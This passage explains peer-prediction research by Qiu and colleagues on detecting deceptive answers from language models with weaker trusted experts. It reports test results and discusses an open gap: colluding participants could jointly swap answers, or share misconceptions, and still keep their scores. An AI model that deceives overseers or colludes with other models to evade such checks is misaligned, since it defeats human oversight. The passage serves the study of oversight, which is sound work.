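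In other tests, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive answers from the same model and varied the size of the expert. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at penalising deception as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger. If this holds for much stronger models, it would be useful to overseers whose only trusted systems are weaker.

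The theorems cover a participant who lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues name collusion among participants as an open problem. Suppose that every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and that the expert's predictions accounted for the swap. Every score would stay the same, because each answer would predict the others exactly as well as before. This is compatible with the theorem on shared expectations, under which no other equilibrium scores higher than honesty but others may score the same. The CCS loss has the same gap, since it doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one. In practice the expert has learned from human text what "yes" means, which makes a wholesale swap unlikely. This offers less protection against participants that learned from the same text and share the same misconceptions, because their errors predict one another without any collusion.
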